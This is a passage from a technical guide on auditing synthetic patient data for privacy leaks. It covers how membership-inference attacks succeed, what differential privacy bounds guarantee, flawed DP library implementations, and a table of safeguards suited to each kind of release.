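| US census table, few columns | 96–100% | not needed |
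| Same table, more columns | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Larger census table | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 80–99%, allowing one wrong pixel |

The leak came mainly from the scores. On the smallest table, the attack recovered about 79% of all training records even when the generator picked each column's value at random. It also recovered more than 95% of its targets from generators with differential privacy, with ε as low as 0.1. The generator's noise couldn't prevent this because the scoring service computed the scores from the real records without adding noise.

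Publishing one file with one set of scores is much less risky. With a single scoring request, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the isolated records in the smallest table, and only 13% to 32% of its guesses were right. It recovered none from the other tables.

The hospital can still use closeness scores internally to catch crude mistakes, but it shouldn't let outsiders compute them. Returning only "pass" or "fail" may not be enough, since an attacker could in principle still find approximate matches. Adding noise to the scores would protect the records, but each request would weaken the privacy guarantee.

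### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that lets an auditor convert attack results into ε applies to every attack on the output, including ones that nobody has invented. To see why, take any attack on one patient, and let *A* be the set of synthetic files that would lead it to answer "member". If her record was in the training data, the hospital's file falls in *A* with probability TPR, the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is FPR, the false positive rate. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, including *A*, so

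TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ.

The same argument applies to the files that lead to the answer "non-member", with the two cases swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ *e*^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Whichever inequality is stricter sets the limit. With δ close to zero, it works out as follows.

| ε | Most members caught at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
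| 9.98 (Israel's birth records) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A differential privacy guarantee is strong at ε = 1, but by ε = 10 it excludes almost nothing. The value of δ also has to be well below 1/*n*, because a procedure that published one of its *n* patients' records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*.

Differential privacy limits attribute inference in the same way. If an attacker could guess a patient's lung disease correctly 80% of the time when her record wasn't used, then at ε = 1, using her record could raise that to at most 93%. Differential privacy doesn't lower the 80%, because it doesn't hide general patterns.

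#### Unlimited samples, but not unlimited refits

By the post-processing theorem, nothing an outsider does with a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee. If the fitted generator is itself differentially private, the hospital can draw any number of samples from it without further privacy loss. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), which sets out a framework for auditing synthetic data, makes the same point about language models. An attack may still get better with more samples, but its success can't exceed the limit set by ε.

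Fitting a second generator to the same patients weakens their privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the two values of ε add up, so a hospital that publishes yearly updates at ε = 1 reaches ε = 5 after five years for anyone included each time.

Samples may also leak less than the generator's privacy limit suggests. For differentially private linear regression, *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) proved a guarantee that gets stronger as fewer records are released. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) then showed that, in simple linear models, releasing even unlimited samples can have a tighter guarantee than releasing the parameters. These proofs don't cover the generators a hospital would normally use, so a hospital shouldn't claim a smaller ε on the grounds that it publishes only a file of samples.

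#### One row or one person

Definitions of differential privacy compare two datasets that differ in one unit, and the hospital has to check what that unit is. Ganev and colleagues define it as one record, while Ganev and De Cristofaro define it as one person's data. These are the same only if each person has one record.

Suppose the hospital protects individual rows at ε = 1, and a patient has 12 rows across linked tables. Removing one row can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of *e*, so removing all 12 of hers can change it by up to a factor of *e*^12, or about 163,000. Her guarantee is therefore ε = 12, which is practically worthless.

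The unit of protection should therefore be all the data about one patient. In practice, the hospital would cap the number of rows each patient can contribute and add enough noise to hide that many rows. This unit may still be too narrow if the data include families. Golob and colleagues inferred the membership of whole households. If five relatives are each protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for the group is only ε = 5.

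ε also depends, though less, on whether the guarantee covers adding or removing a unit or replacing it with another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a generator with ε = 1 for adding or removing a unit may have an ε of up to 2 for replacing one. The hospital needs to know which version each product uses before comparing their ε values.

#### Software that breaks the guarantee

In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six implementations of three differentially private generators. For each experiment they trained 10,000 models, some with a chosen target record and some without it, and compared the measured leakage with the advertised ε.

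Four implementations read the list of categories or the range of values directly from the private data. This is the same kind of leak as the lone native of the Netherlands in the census data, and adding noise later can't repair it. One of the four also reused a random seed, which made its noise predictable. A fifth implementation, which its developers had successfully submitted to a NIST competition, broke its guarantee because of how it stopped training early. The hospital can avoid the first problem by taking categories and ranges from a public codebook instead of its own patients' data.

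The counting attack detected a violation in 16 of 24 experiments, but closest-record distance detected one in only seven. In the nine experiments where only the counting attack detected a violation, its AUC was at least 0.95, while that of closest-record distance was about 0.5.

This weakens the evidence in *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), which describes a differentially private release of behavioural health data. A test using closest-record distance found practically no leakage at ε = 10, and the paper concludes that ε = 5 is fairly conservative. But the test covered only eight records, and its attack can miss severe leaks.

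Even the counting attack can't confirm that software is correct. For the generator MST at ε = 4, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 3.10 when they had the fitted model and specially designed data, but zero from the samples alone. A hospital that relies on a stated ε therefore needs someone to inspect the code and test the generator with access to the fitted model. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) audits several libraries and lists the versions it examined, so the hospital can start there.

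Even when the software is correct, models trained at the same ε can leak different amounts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, cites evidence that batch size, learning rate and the number of training steps all affect how well attacks work in practice.

#### The cost in usefulness

The noise can make the data useless. In tests by Ward and colleagues, LevAtt failed against DP-2Stage, a language-model generator with ε = 10. But classifiers trained on DP-2Stage's output had an average AUC of 0.50 on real data, no better than guessing, compared with 0.92 for those trained on RealTabFormer's output.

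Published claims of usefulness also need checking. PATE-GAN's six public versions contained a total of 19 privacy violations, and Ganev and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original paper's results with any of them. The output's usefulness, measured as improvement over guessing, was 25% to 77% lower than reported. One version came within about 3% of the reported results, but only when Ganev and colleagues gave it the exact share of each label in the private data, which the privacy guarantee didn't cover.

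Differential privacy tends to degrade data on rare groups the most. On a table of card transactions in which only 0.17% were fraudulent, four of the six versions produced data that were useless or nearly useless for detecting fraud. This is hard to avoid because hiding whether any one person was included also blurs patterns that depend on a few people. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to a large cancer register than to a study of 200 patients with a rare tumour, for which a secure research environment may be the only way to share useful data.

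### Matching the safeguards to the release

The hospital should start with the simplest change that addresses the leak found in the audit, such as merging a rare category or rounding a column. It must then refit the generator if necessary and repeat the test on the new output. If patients are still exposed, it must choose between restricting access, using differential privacy and accepting less accurate data, or not releasing the data.

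Choosing whose records to test takes extra care when the synthetic data is text. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) warns that random or artificial targets can miss leakage concentrated in a few distinctive records. An auditor of synthetic clinic letters should therefore test real letters about unusual patients as well as planted letters.

The table assumes that the auditor also tests attribute inference against held-out patients wherever the data contain a sensitive attribute.

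| What the hospital shares | Attacks to run | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic table, published | Closest-record and edit distance; density ratios with public statistics or reference data; counting attacks on random and isolated patients | Round long numbers, merge rare categories and limit the file's size; use differential privacy if leaks remain |
| Linked tables | The same attacks, plus attacks on each patient's full set of rows and on families | Cap the rows per patient; make the patient the unit of protection |
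| Sampling interface | The same attacks at the largest volume that users could pool; linear reconstruction; requests aimed at rare groups | Limit total draws across all users; offer no scoring service; use differential privacy for open-ended access |
| Downloadable generator | Attacks on very large samples and on the parameters | Differential privacy during training; changes made at sampling time don't help, because users can switch them off |
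| Table in a secure environment | Attacks that use the real records approved users may hold | Control what users bring in and take out; ban linkage; keep the release small |
| Synthetic text, published | Word-pair attacks on planted and naturally distinctive texts | Remove names and copied passages; use differential privacy with the patient as the unit |
| Image or text model that answers prompts | Prompts based on real captions or the openings of real letters, for single records and for all of a patient's records | Restrict access and total requests; remove duplicates before training; use differential privacy |
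| Explanations of a model's decisions | Attacks for synthetic tables, run on a large pooled collection | Avoid methods that return real records; limit how many explanations one party can collect |
| Classifier trained on synthetic data | Attacks on its confidence scores, with members and non-members from the same source | Return only the label where users don't need the score |
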